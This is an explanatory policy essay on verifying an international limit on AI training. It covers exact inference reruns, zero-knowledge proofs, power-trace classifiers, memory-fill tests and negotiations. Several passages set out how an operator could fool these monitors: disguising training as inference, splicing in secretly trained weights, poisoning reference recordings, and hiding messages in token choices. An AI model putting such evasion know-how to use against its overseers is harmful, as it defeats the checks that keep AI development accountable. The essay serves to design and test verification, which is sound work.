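An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time by splitting them among many small circuits and combining the partial sums. The order of addition affects the total, and it depends on the chip's design, the software, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processes together. The software splits the work differently for different batch sizes. A chatbot company groups whatever requests arrive at the same moment, so the same question can run in a batch of 5 at night and a batch of 60 at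 noon. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya ran language models on various NVIDIA chips with two widely used, unmodified inference programs. When he kept the chip type, software, weights and batch size the same, the outputs matched to the last bit, even on different physical cards at two cloud companies. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. In his tests, only some models with compressed weights used these routines, and switching one of those models to another routine removed the problem.

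For an exact rerun, the Prover has to record the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size at every step. The first four rarely change, and the batch size adds one number per step. The Prover must also keep the random numbers used to choose the chatbot's tokens.

Recording only the batch size at each step may not always be enough. Cankaya found that the other requests in a batch affected an answer only through their number, not their content. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports an exception in tests of text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers. Here too, repeated runs were identical, and most programs gave slightly different results at different batch sizes. But with one program that compresses numbers to 8 bits while running, results shifted by up to 0.03 depending on what else was in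 the batch. For software of that type, the Prover would have to store whole batches, and an audit of one customer's request would involve other customers' requests.

### Exact and approximate checks

The auditors do not need the same chips as the Prover. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA chip. In one test on part of a small language model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched the real chip's. In principle, China could use Chinese processors to repeat a job that ran on American chips and expect an identical result, which is what the three-cluster design requires.

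The program runs slowly, but Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of processors would be enough if sampling is sparse. It does not yet cover other companies' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts to process each token. Most leading models now have this design. He expects both extensions to be feasible without new science.

Other methods avoid the need to record batch sizes, or accept that reruns will differ a little. Cankaya describes several, with these costs:

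| Method | Treatment of rounding | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cankaya's exact rerun | Records the conditions and reproduces every bit | One extra number per step, with no slower settings |
| Thinking Machines Lab's software | Adds in the same order at every batch size | About 20 percent of throughput |
| DeepSeek's V4 software | Adds in the same order at every batch size | "Minimal", by the company's own account |
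| Verde | Fixes the order of operations and uses 32-bit numbers, so that different NVIDIA chips agree | No figure given |
| DiFR | Accepts small differences and applies a statistical test | No figure given |

The difference between a 20 percent loss and a "minimal" one is worth a lot of money. At a site of 100,000 chips, a 20 percent loss is equivalent to switching off 20,000 of them, which would cost far more than the taps and the audit facility together. Both figures come from companies measuring their own software, so the loss on another company's system may differ.

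Software that adds in a fixed order also removes some evidence. With ordinary software, a Prover that adds an undeclared job to a batch changes the batch size, which usually changes the rounding in the declared answers, so an exact rerun would expose the extra job. With fixed-order software, the declared answers are the same whether or not another job ran in the batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the inspectors want to check. Even then, the evidence would be imperfect, because some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, occasionally gave identical results.

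Unlike the other methods, DiFR feeds the whole recorded answer through the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it again token by token, and tests whether the model would plausibly have produced it. This can show that the Prover used a different model or a lower-precision version of the same one. But any tolerance in the check leaves room to hide messages in the choice of tokens. An approximate check is therefore enough to determine which model answered a customer, but only an exact check can show that the answer contained no hidden message.

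### Why training is harder to rerun

Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Training also includes a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight, and a step that combines the adjustments from many chips. Standard software for these stages is more likely than inference software to add numbers in the order they arrive, which can change how the results are rounded. Fixed-order alternatives exist, and DeepSeek already uses them because they make its training runs more stable and easier to repeat. Rounding in training therefore looks solvable if the Prover uses fixed-order software.

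The size of the job is a greater obstacle. Auditors need the weights and the request to rerun a chatbot's answer, but to rerun a training step they need the exact state that the previous step left behind. If each step uses 30 million tokens, training the earlier example model, with 500 billion weights and 30 trillion tokens of training data, takes a million steps of 9×10^19 operations each. A cluster of 100 H100s could rerun one step in 15 minutes. But if the Prover had saved the state only once every thousand steps, the cluster might have to rerun up to a thousand steps to check one, which would take up to about ten days.

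The Prover could shorten the rerun by handing over a hash of the state after every step. When the Verifier picks a step, the Prover recreates the state just before it on its own large cluster, and the hash of the recreated state must match the one handed over earlier. The facility then reruns only the chosen step. This works only if training is repeatable to the last bit, since a single different bit would change the hash.

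Random sampling also protects less well against cheating in training, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The Prover could secretly train a model elsewhere and load its weights into the declared run at a single step. If the run has a million steps and the rest are honest, a random audit has a one-in-a-million chance of picking the false one, and 10,000 audits would miss it 99 percent of the time. The Verifier would need some other clue, such as a sudden improvement in the model's test results or a trillion-byte file that the taps recorded on its way in.

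### A shared data center on neutral ground

Harack and colleagues, at Oxford, propose doing the checking instead in a neutral data center controlled by a third country or an international institution. The Prover and the Verifier would both inspect and monitor it, and nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. The Prover's own data centers would produce commitments as they work, through confidential computing or special network equipment. Later, the Prover would send encrypted data to the neutral site, where computers would confirm that the data match the commitments, run the agreed tests, report the results to both sides and delete everything.

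This arrangement lets the Verifier use secret tests, such as questions about biological weapons. In Cankaya's facility, every input goes to all the clusters, including the Prover's, so the Prover would learn the questions. At the neutral site, confidential computing is meant to hide the questions from the Prover and the model from the Verifier.

The Prover takes a larger risk, because its weights have to leave the building. Both sides would also have to trust the same protected chips, and people with physical access have repeatedly broken such protections. Under Cankaya's plan, sensitive data never leave the Prover's site, even in encrypted form, and the two governments don't have to trust the same chips. But every large data center would need its own guarded audit facility, and each one would be another place where secrets could leak. Cankaya has not settled whether a few shared facilities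 would be safer.

Harack and colleagues propose letting either government wipe or destroy the neutral site's memory if someone attacks the building. They suggest building several sites in different countries to keep a host country from using the site as leverage. They think construction could plausibly start immediately, but they concede that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They also think the whole field depends heavily on whether such a site is feasible.

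They also describe a way to check a model before its owner can use it. The training cluster would encrypt the finished weights with two keys, one from each government, and the Verifier would release its key only after the model had passed. A forbidden model would stay locked instead of being discovered in an audit months later. But the Prover would have to accept that the Verifier, a rival, could keep an extremely expensive model locked by repeatedly raising doubts.

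### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, the method the warhead physicists adapted, can show mathematically that a Prover's job was genuine. Nobody would then have to rerun the job, and the Verifier's computers would never touch the Prover's data. The Prover commits to the model's weights and then produces a certificate that the model turns a given request into a given answer. Roughly speaking, the Prover writes the calculation as a huge system of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random test questions about them, almost all of which would expose false values. The Verifier can check the certificate in its own country and learns nothing about the weights.

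Producing a certificate takes far more computation than the calculation it certifies. Cankaya cites an early system, ZKML, that needed about an hour on 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory for a model with only 81 million weights. A later one, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on a single A100, the predecessor of the H100, to certify one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Running at half its theoretical speed, the A100 needs roughly a third of a second for the pass itself, so the certificate takes about 2,400 times as long.

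Sampling makes this more practical. At zkLLM's speed, one chip can produce about 108 certificates a day, so 100 chips can produce 10,800, enough to bring the violating share below 0.03 percent. Those 100 chips are 0.05 percent of the 200,000 at Cankaya's site. Extrapolating from much smaller models, Cankaya expects each certificate to take ten times as long for a model a hundred times larger, which would raise the requirement to 1,000 chips, or 0.5 percent. Long texts would also take more time. If the time grew only in proportion to length, a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take one chip about 11 hours even with the 13-billion-weight model.

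Precision is a harder problem than overhead. These systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips work with rounded fractions, so the certificate covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. The answers will sometimes differ, so the Verifier must again accept small mismatches. Imitating the chip's exact rounding inside a proof would solve this, but Cankaya describes it as an open and intricate problem. The usual systems also make public the model's architecture, including its number of layers, which developers may want to keep secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture, but only for convolutional networks, a type of model used mainly for images.

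Cankaya therefore treats proofs as a second plan, to adopt if they mature. His first plan needs less new mathematics but much more guarding. A working proof system would remove the first plan's most dangerous part, a programmable computer that the Verifier controls and that handles the Prover's weights.

### The first pilots

Amodo's pilot system for rerunning workloads will use DiFR on a rack of NVIDIA H200s, a successor to the H100. Because DiFR tolerates small differences between runs, the pilot should show how reliably auditors can tell which model ran, but it will not show whether an exact rerun is practical on a busy commercial system.

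Lucid Computing has fitted its monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team attacks the equipment, decides what to test and publishes the results, including the failures. The team's independence is valuable because developers who test their own equipment tend to try the attacks they have already prepared for.

Amodo's post describes both projects but reports no results from either. Lucid's attackers could measure *d*, the value missing from the sampling rule. If they planted 50 violations among ordinary jobs and the audits recognised 45, *d* would be about 0.9 for violations of that kind, and 10,000 clean audits would rule out a share above 0.033 percent. If the audits recognised only 5, *d* would be about 0.1, and 10,000 clean audits would rule out only a share above 0.3 percent, ten times the limit given by the simple formula.

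## Measuring power and testing memory for hidden work

Reruns and boundary taps could both miss a secret model that the Prover trains on a declared cluster and keeps there. Inspectors can also look for such hidden work by measuring how hard the chips are running, or by filling the chips' memory with useless data so that a hidden model has no room.

### Adding up the chip-days

Both methods feed into a sum that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call compute accounting:

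unexplained = chips × time − declared work − idle time

In the earlier example of 20,000 chips over 90 days, declared jobs left 1.2 million chip-days unexplained. If power meters show that chips stood idle for 900,000 of those, the Prover still has to explain 300,000. At the usual rate of 10^15 operations a second, the chips could have performed 2.6×10^25 operations in that time, about a quarter of the sample limit.

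Idle time is fairly easy to measure, because an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. Estimating how many chip-days the declared work should have taken is much harder. A chip's utilisation, the share of its theoretical speed that a job achieves, can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, according to Baker and colleagues.

Suppose the Prover declares a training run of 9×10^25 operations on chips with a theoretical speed of 2×10^15 operations a second. The run takes 1.04 million chip-days at 50 percent utilisation and 1.30 million at 40 percent. If the Verifier accepts 40 percent as normal but the Prover secretly reaches 50, the Prover gains 260,000 chip-days, enough for 2.25×10^25 hidden operations. If the Verifier assumes 50 percent, an honest operator who reaches only 40 will have 260,000 chip-days it cannot account for. Baker and colleagues would assume high utilisation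 and help honest operators reach it, though they concede that this help would give technology to a rival.

### How much work a power meter can rule out

Inspectors would have difficulty working out the number of operations from the electricity used, because the energy per operation varies a great deal. It depends on the precision of the numbers, the values being multiplied, the distance the data travel inside the chip, and the voltage. The Prover controls these factors, and inspectors cannot read them from a power meter.

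Suppose a job with no hidden work could use anywhere from 2 to 3 units of energy per operation. The Prover runs a trillion declared operations at 2 units each, using 2 trillion units. The Verifier has to allow for 3 units each, so it would find the total suspicious only above 3 trillion. The Prover can use the remaining trillion units to run half a trillion hidden operations, also at 2 units each.

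Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, turn this into a general limit:

hidden operations ≤ ((highest − lowest cost) × declared operations + spare overhead) ÷ lowest hidden cost

Overhead is the energy used for cooling, idling and everything else besides computation. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. Rerunning the declared job helps the Verifier by narrowing the gap between the highest and lowest energy per operation, but it doesn't show how little energy per operation the Prover can use for the hidden job.

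Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on NVIDIA A100s. They express the amount of work that could be hidden as a share of all the work the machine could have done in the number format the Prover declared. In the worst case, the share is 1.16. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise, faster format, and because the calculation combines the worst value of each quantity even if no real job could reach all of them at once. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide a share of at least 0.41. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include rerunning the declared work at an observed voltage and clock speed, the share falls to 0.059.

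If the same shares held for H100s, a Prover with 20,000 chips could hide 10^26 operations in about 71 days at a share of 0.41, or in about 16 months at 0.059. With 100,000 chips, it could hide them in 98 days even at the smaller share. The calculation also assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared job ran. An energy total is therefore too weak to enforce the sample rule at the largest sites.

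A few ordinary meters can cover a whole data center, but inspectors then have to subtract the power used by pumps, fans and other processors, which introduces error. Metering each chip avoids that error but may require redesigning thousands of servers.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors can learn more from how power rises and falls than from the total. Training has two phases that inference lacks, the backward pass and the weight update. The update mostly moves data and does little calculation, so power briefly dips. In a large training run, thousands of chips also reach peak power at the same time. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left about 3 percent of the power capacity unused, compared with 21 percent for inference.

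Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether an outsider could recognise these patterns (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The chip ran 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and 25 other tasks. A classifier trained on labelled traces distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models that were not in those traces.

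They then recorded another 680 traces, disguising training as inference in four ways. The table shows the share of training traces that the classifier recognised, with 95 percent intervals across the 17 models.

| Disguise | Classifier trained on honest traces only | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
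| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the update is shorter and harder to notice. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically to detect the dip in power, detection of this disguise rose to at least 98 percent. LoRA is mainly a way to adapt a finished model and would be a poor way to build a new one, so this disguise threatens limits on further training more than it threatens the sample rule.

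The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full training. A secret run that would normally take 116 days on ten thousand chips would instead take about 160 to 380 days, giving inspectors more time to find it.

Chips also report their own power, temperature and memory use, and inspectors could read these figures without installing a sensor. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier on 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference jobs and 19 others. Across nine types of chip, the classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall, but only 43 to 87 percent accurate in a harder adversarial test. A Prover who controls the software could also replace the readings with a recording of innocent work. An external sensor prevents this as long as the Prover cannot reach it.

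Even at 97 percent accuracy, errors would overwhelm inspectors who treated every trace separately. A site with 100,000 chips produces about 1.7 billion five-second traces a day, of which about 52 million would be misclassified. Inspectors would have to look for patterns that persist over time and across many chips. This should be possible for a training run that lasts months, but nobody has tested it on a large cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the rhythm of training in the power use of a whole data center, but its traces are simulated.

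*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the patterns of training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as developers spend more compute on inference and find more powerful ways to adapt finished models.

Inspectors could also use antennas, microphones and thermal cameras. Radio and magnetic signals can follow rapid changes in current. Heat builds up and fades slowly, so a thermal camera is better at showing that a server is busy than at showing what it is doing. Kimpson and colleagues leave these signals to later work.

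### Comparing the trace with the declared work

A classifier built to detect training may miss a disguise that its designers never tested. The alternative is to record what the declared work looks like and flag anything else.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle. A program learned the normal pattern of current from recordings of this work only. It then checked the current in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows did not fit the pattern.

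The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But nearly all of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was inference, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is still very uncertain.

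One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip, but 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day. The monitor could be less sensitive, because the sample rule does not require detecting five seconds of training. An alarm also means only that the work did not match the declaration, and ordinary scientific computing set off the monitor almost continuously.

The method's main weakness is that the operator controls the chip while inspectors record its normal work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold from 28 minutes of supposedly honest work. Adding a minute and a half of training to those recordings made the monitor miss every window of the disguised run that was hardest to detect. The monitor raised no extra false alarms and still recognised undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Warhead inspectors face the same difficulty with the reference warhead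 they compare others against.

An honest mistake can do similar damage. In one trial, the program was trained only on answer generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idle time. This raised the threshold so high that the monitor missed all 188 bursts and raised no false alarms. Recordings also go out of date. With a reference taken from about four minutes of one job, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days.

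Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions, under conditions that prevent the operator from training, and then testing the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles the declared work. This would be much harder at a commercial site than it was with one small model, because the site may serve dozens of models under changing demand and inspectors would need a recording of every kind of declared work. Kimpson's disguises also did not adapt to the monitor or include the LoRA mixture that was hardest to detect in the earlier experiments.

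### Filling a chip's memory

A chip can run a model quickly only if the model's weights are in the chip's own fast memory or very close by. A memory test works by leaving no space there for the weights.

Suppose a chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The Verifier has the Prover fill 78 of them with random data and then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations. The data have to be random because the Prover could compress a regular pattern and use the space it saved. The remaining 2 gigabytes can hold at most a billion weights at two bytes each, or 4 billion if the Prover stores each weight in half a byte. Either would leave no memory for the calculation.

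If a Prover discards 10 of the 78 gigabytes to make room for a model, about 13 percent of the data is missing. The chance that 50 random questions all fall outside the missing part is about one in a thousand. If the Prover discards only 1 gigabyte, that chance is about half with 50 questions, but only 2 percent with 300.

The leftover memory adds up across a cluster. The weights of the 500-billion-weight model from earlier examples take up 1,000 gigabytes, so they would fit in the 2 gigabytes left over on each of 500 chips. The model would run badly, because each answer would have to pass through hundreds of chips, and training it would need several times as much memory. Still, inspectors cannot judge the test one chip at a time unless they control the links between chips.

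A chip whose memory is full of test data cannot run a large declared model either, so the simplest use of the test is to confirm that supposedly idle chips are empty. On a working chip, the Verifier could fill only the space that the declared job does not need. If the job uses 60 gigabytes, adding 18 gigabytes of random data leaves the same 2 gigabytes free. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a related scheme that keeps a block of test data in the chip's memory during normal work, and the Verifier asks about it at random times.

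### Why the answer has to be fast

Without a time limit, the Prover could keep the random data on a disk or another server and fetch each answer on request, leaving the chip's own memory free for a hidden model. The Verifier must therefore require each answer sooner than the data could arrive from elsewhere.

The differences in timing are very small. Cankaya gives about 0.1 microseconds for reading a server's main memory, 1 to 2 microseconds for fetching data from another server over a fast network, and a few microseconds for one of the fastest disks. A Verifier whose connection delay varied by 10 microseconds could not tell these apart. The timing device would therefore have to be close to the server, and Cankaya knows of nobody who has shown that such a device can distinguish one server's memory from another's. Inspectors could avoid the problem by disconnecting the server during the test,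 or by filling every connected memory at once.

The Prover could also throw the data away and recalculate the answers whenever the fill comes from a short starting number, as it does in the first experiments on AI servers.

### Amodo's first memory wipes

Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes tests of a full wipe, in which the Prover overwrites all of a machine's memory with random data and proves that nothing survived. Sending that data over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours for a rack with 500 terabytes of memory and storage, so the machine generates the data itself from a number that the Verifier supplies.

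Each stored value is a hash that depends on earlier hashes. A Prover who deletes a value has to recalculate a long series of hashes to recover it. Amodo assumed that an answer must arrive within a millisecond. Its server's main processor could calculate 40.9 million short hashes a second:

40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900 hashes

Amodo designed the fill so that recovering a missing value in the main memory takes at least 65,536 hashes, which is too many to finish in time.

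This protection requires a lot of computation because the machine has to calculate many intermediate hashes that it does not keep. In one version, filling 130 gibibytes (about 140 gigabytes) needed more than 2,000 times as many hashes as the memory could hold and would have taken about 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller sections and filling them in parallel was much faster. Amodo has not wiped a tray of newer GB200 chips, but it estimates from measurements on H200 equipment that one tray would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. This estimate comes from a corrected version of its published figures, which at first left out part of the security requirement.

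Disks are the main obstacle because they take so long to fill. A one-terabyte drive advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second slowed to an average of about 160 and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill. At that speed, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than a day. If operators kept storage outside the computing trays, inspectors could wipe the trays more often, but they would still have to deal with the disks.

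So far, Amodo has demonstrated the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached disk. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports what it describes as the first practical tests of such methods, also on small devices. On a large server, some memory has to hold the operating system and drivers. Amodo expects to keep this below one gibibyte. It has not worked out how to wipe the memory in network switches.

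Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 chips brings in nearly $80 million a day, so wiping everything at once would cost about $2.3 million in lost revenue if it took 43 minutes and nearly $80 million if it took a day. A wipe also proves only that the memory was clean at that moment. The Prover could load a hidden model again an hour later, so inspectors would still need network taps to record incoming data.

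### What the sensors could reveal

A detailed power trace can expose the secrets that inspectors are supposed to protect. Kimpson and colleagues note that researchers have worked out the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work that reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a mixture-of-experts model were active. Even a coarse trace can show how long each training step takes, which is a clue to the model's size.

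Recording less detail reduces the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one reading in every 256. The raw trace could also stay in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read the sensors' records on site, under the owner's supervision, and that the owner examine a random sample of the sensors for hidden functions. Alternatively, the sealed audit facility could do the comparison and release only alarms. But a rigged sensor could leak secrets through false alarms, as a rigged audit cluster could through deliberate faults, so the Prover also has a reason to want few false alarms.

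Memory wipes reveal much less. The answers consist of random data that the Verifier can already calculate, so they contain nothing about the model that was in memory before. The Prover can even write the filling program itself, because the Verifier checks only whether the answers are correct and how quickly they arrive.

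## What to prepare before talks and what to decide in them

If the United States and China adopted the sample rule tomorrow, inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but they would have to wait years for some of the equipment that shows what the chips compute. The table compares the main measures.

| Measure | Readiness | Time to deploy | Access needed | Secrets exposed | Main unsolved problem |
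|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and sealing chips | Usable now | Can start at once; a full count could take a year or more | Server halls, factories, sales records | Number, type and location of chips | Chips missing from old records |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Intelligence agencies already do it | None | None until a challenge inspection | Few until a challenge inspection | Unknown detection rate against a determined state |
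| Location checks and attestation | Available on recent chips | Probably months, by software update | Network connection to each chip | Rough location, firmware version | Keys the owner might extract; a checking service run by the manufacturer |
| Guarantee processors in new chips | Design and early development | Several years, then the time to replace old chips | A device beside every chip | Whatever the processor signs | An enclosure that can withstand a state |
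| Taps at the boundary | Parts on sale; full design only simulated | One to a few years | Every outside cable, with permanent guards | Almost none if the design works | Guarding every other way out |
| Taps between chips | Optical taps on sale; copper taps not in production | Several years | Cables inside the cluster | Samples of the calculation, if they leave the sealed facility | Lost light; racks too large to tap inside |
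| Reruns in a sealed facility | First pilots | One to a few years | Weights and customers' data, inside the site | Only verdicts, unless someone rigs a machine | Recognising violations; rerunning training |
| Power sensors | Tested on single chips | Unknown | Servers' power cables | Length of training steps, perhaps the model's structure | False alarms; honest reference recordings |
| Memory wipes | Full wipe shown only on a very small computer | Unknown | Machines taken out of service | Almost none | Slow disks; models reloaded afterwards |

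The times are rough estimates because nobody has used these measures under an AI agreement. For boundary taps and reruns, the table combines Scott Alexander's estimate of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring equipment with Harack and colleagues' estimate of a few years.

With the measures that are ready now (a chip register, seals and power meters), inspectors could verify a cap on the number of chips or a shutdown of data centers, but they could not confirm that a company still training AI models had stayed under a limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that without better technology, "pacing" AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it". Governments that want to limit training therefore have more reason to pay for research on verification than governments that want to halt it.

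### What "pacing" would require

The word "pacing" comes from the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier". In it, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major developers signed.

The letter did not specify what pacing would mean in practice. IFP suggests that the government and companies set risk thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a company crossed one, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers or to safety work. The American government could enforce such limits at home through the courts, but IFP worries that this would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

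This rule would be much harder to verify between states than the sample rule. An AI agent that designs training experiments and an agent that writes software for a bank both run as inference. Their power traces would look much alike, and a count of operations would not distinguish them. Inspectors would have to examine the agents' work inside a sealed facility and decide which tasks counted as AI research. Only the audits in the table could do that, and nobody has measured how many violations of such a rule they would detect.

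### The talks so far

The two governments are not negotiating any such rule. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI under their mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

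On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be useful, but it would not involve inspecting chips or data centers. The governments scheduled another round of talks for 27 November (UDN, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September round, so economic officials are in charge.

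Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The measures in the table would be of little help, because the rule concerns who gives an order, not what a chip computes.

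Trump said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

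### Prototypes and hostile tests

Engineers can do a great deal before diplomats begin talks, and they have begun to agree on what to build. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley for about 40 people from companies, universities and think tanks. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that they mostly agreed on a minimum design. The Prover declares its workloads, and the Verifier checks them with devices outside the chips and a sealed cluster that can send out very little data. This is essentially the combination of network taps and reruns. Engineers could fit the devices to existing data centers, and neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

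The participants thought small demonstrations built from ordinary components could represent the final equipment fairly well, but they had not settled which components to use. Programmable network cards are easier to experiment with, while custom circuits on reprogrammable chips are more secure. The participants also found a possible conflict with Security Level 5, a very strict standard for protecting model weights, because it may require encryption on the links that inspectors want to tap. IFP wants American companies to work toward both that level of security and verification, so engineers should test the two in the same building.

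IFP proposes organizing the research around a new body, the AI Verification Consortium. Industry would lead it jointly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests advanced models. The consortium would decide what inspectors need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and provide them with hardware. Hardware is a serious obstacle for small teams, because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack more than $3 million.

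IFP also proposes a contest in which each team gets a cluster of under one megawatt, enough power for about 700 H100s. The teams sign mock agreements about how they will use their chips. They can win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team broke one. The contest could show what share of violations audits detect, which is the most important number to know about them. But it would test only the attacks its entrants can devise, and a national laboratory might find others.

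IFP wants American intelligence agencies to join in attacking a pilot data center, because their skill would make the test more realistic. But an agency that found a flaw would have a motive to keep it secret for use against a rival's inspectors. Chinese officials would know this and put little trust in an American agency's report that it had found no flaws. Each government would therefore need to have its own people attack the equipment.

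### False alarms, registers and buildings

Engineers should also measure how often the equipment raises an alarm over honest work, and that takes many chips. Suppose negotiators would accept one false alarm a day from power sensors at a site with 100,000 chips, or one per 100,000 chip-days. By the same rule as for clean audits, engineers would need about 300,000 chip-days without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor was that good:

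3 ÷ 300,000 = 1 in 100,000

Collecting this evidence would take 14 months on a contest cluster of 700 chips, or one month on 10,000 chips in a commercial data center. The monitor that Kimpson tested on one chip raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, so its false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 270,000. The monitor could be much less sensitive, since the sample rule is about months of training.

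Each state can prepare its chip register alone. If the world's stock doubles every year, a register of new sales that begins three years before an agreement will cover seven-eighths of the chips by the time governments sign. A government that did not want to reveal its register yet could give its rival a hash of the register combined with a long random number, so that nobody could guess the contents. If it later revealed the register, the rival could use the hash to check that nobody had altered it since, but not that it was accurate to begin with.

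Owners can also build data centers that are ready for inspection, with room for the sealed audit racks, physically separate networks, a few guarded entry points for outside cables, and optical parts with enough spare light for splitters. By Cankaya's estimates, the equipment to sample traffic between chips costs about $25,000 for a block of 256 H100s, and the block can earn $100,000 a day. Shutting down a working block for one day to install the equipment would therefore cost about four times as much as the equipment itself. In a new building, technicians could avoid that loss by installing it before the block starts running.

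IFP proposes a fully verifiable data center, which would test how the parts work together. Prototypes that work separately may interfere with one another when combined. For example, the warden on a network connection might delay traffic enough to change how requests are batched, and auditors need the batch sizes to reproduce an answer exactly. IFP expects to need a series of pilots before it has a complete prototype.

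American companies may soon gain some experience with outside checks. Several have signed an accord with the Trump administration and promised to hire external auditors for model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. However, an auditor chosen by the company is very different from a foreign inspector with a tap on its cables, and the accord does not cover how the companies use every chip.

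### Who should do the research

IFP's consortium could start soonest, because it needs no consent from China and could begin with private money. IFP compares the research to Project Vela, the American program that improved earthquake monitoring. But Vela put standard instruments in more than 60 countries, which let foreign scientists work with the same data. A consortium of American companies and agencies would have to plan similar access for foreign scientists. Otherwise, China would receive a finished American system.

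IFP's other recommendations make this harder. It wants the United States to tighten export controls and extend its lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years, partly for leverage in negotiations. A larger lead could give American companies time to be careful, but it would also let Chinese officials argue that verification and export controls are part of one American plan to keep China behind.

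Harack and colleagues at Oxford propose that governments begin building neutral data centers in third countries, where both sides could bring encrypted evidence for checking. An early pilot could run harmless models and test whether rivals can guard a building together. It would be politically harder to start than a laboratory prototype because it would need a host country and at least some cooperation from both governments. It would also reveal very little about undeclared work at sites that never send evidence.

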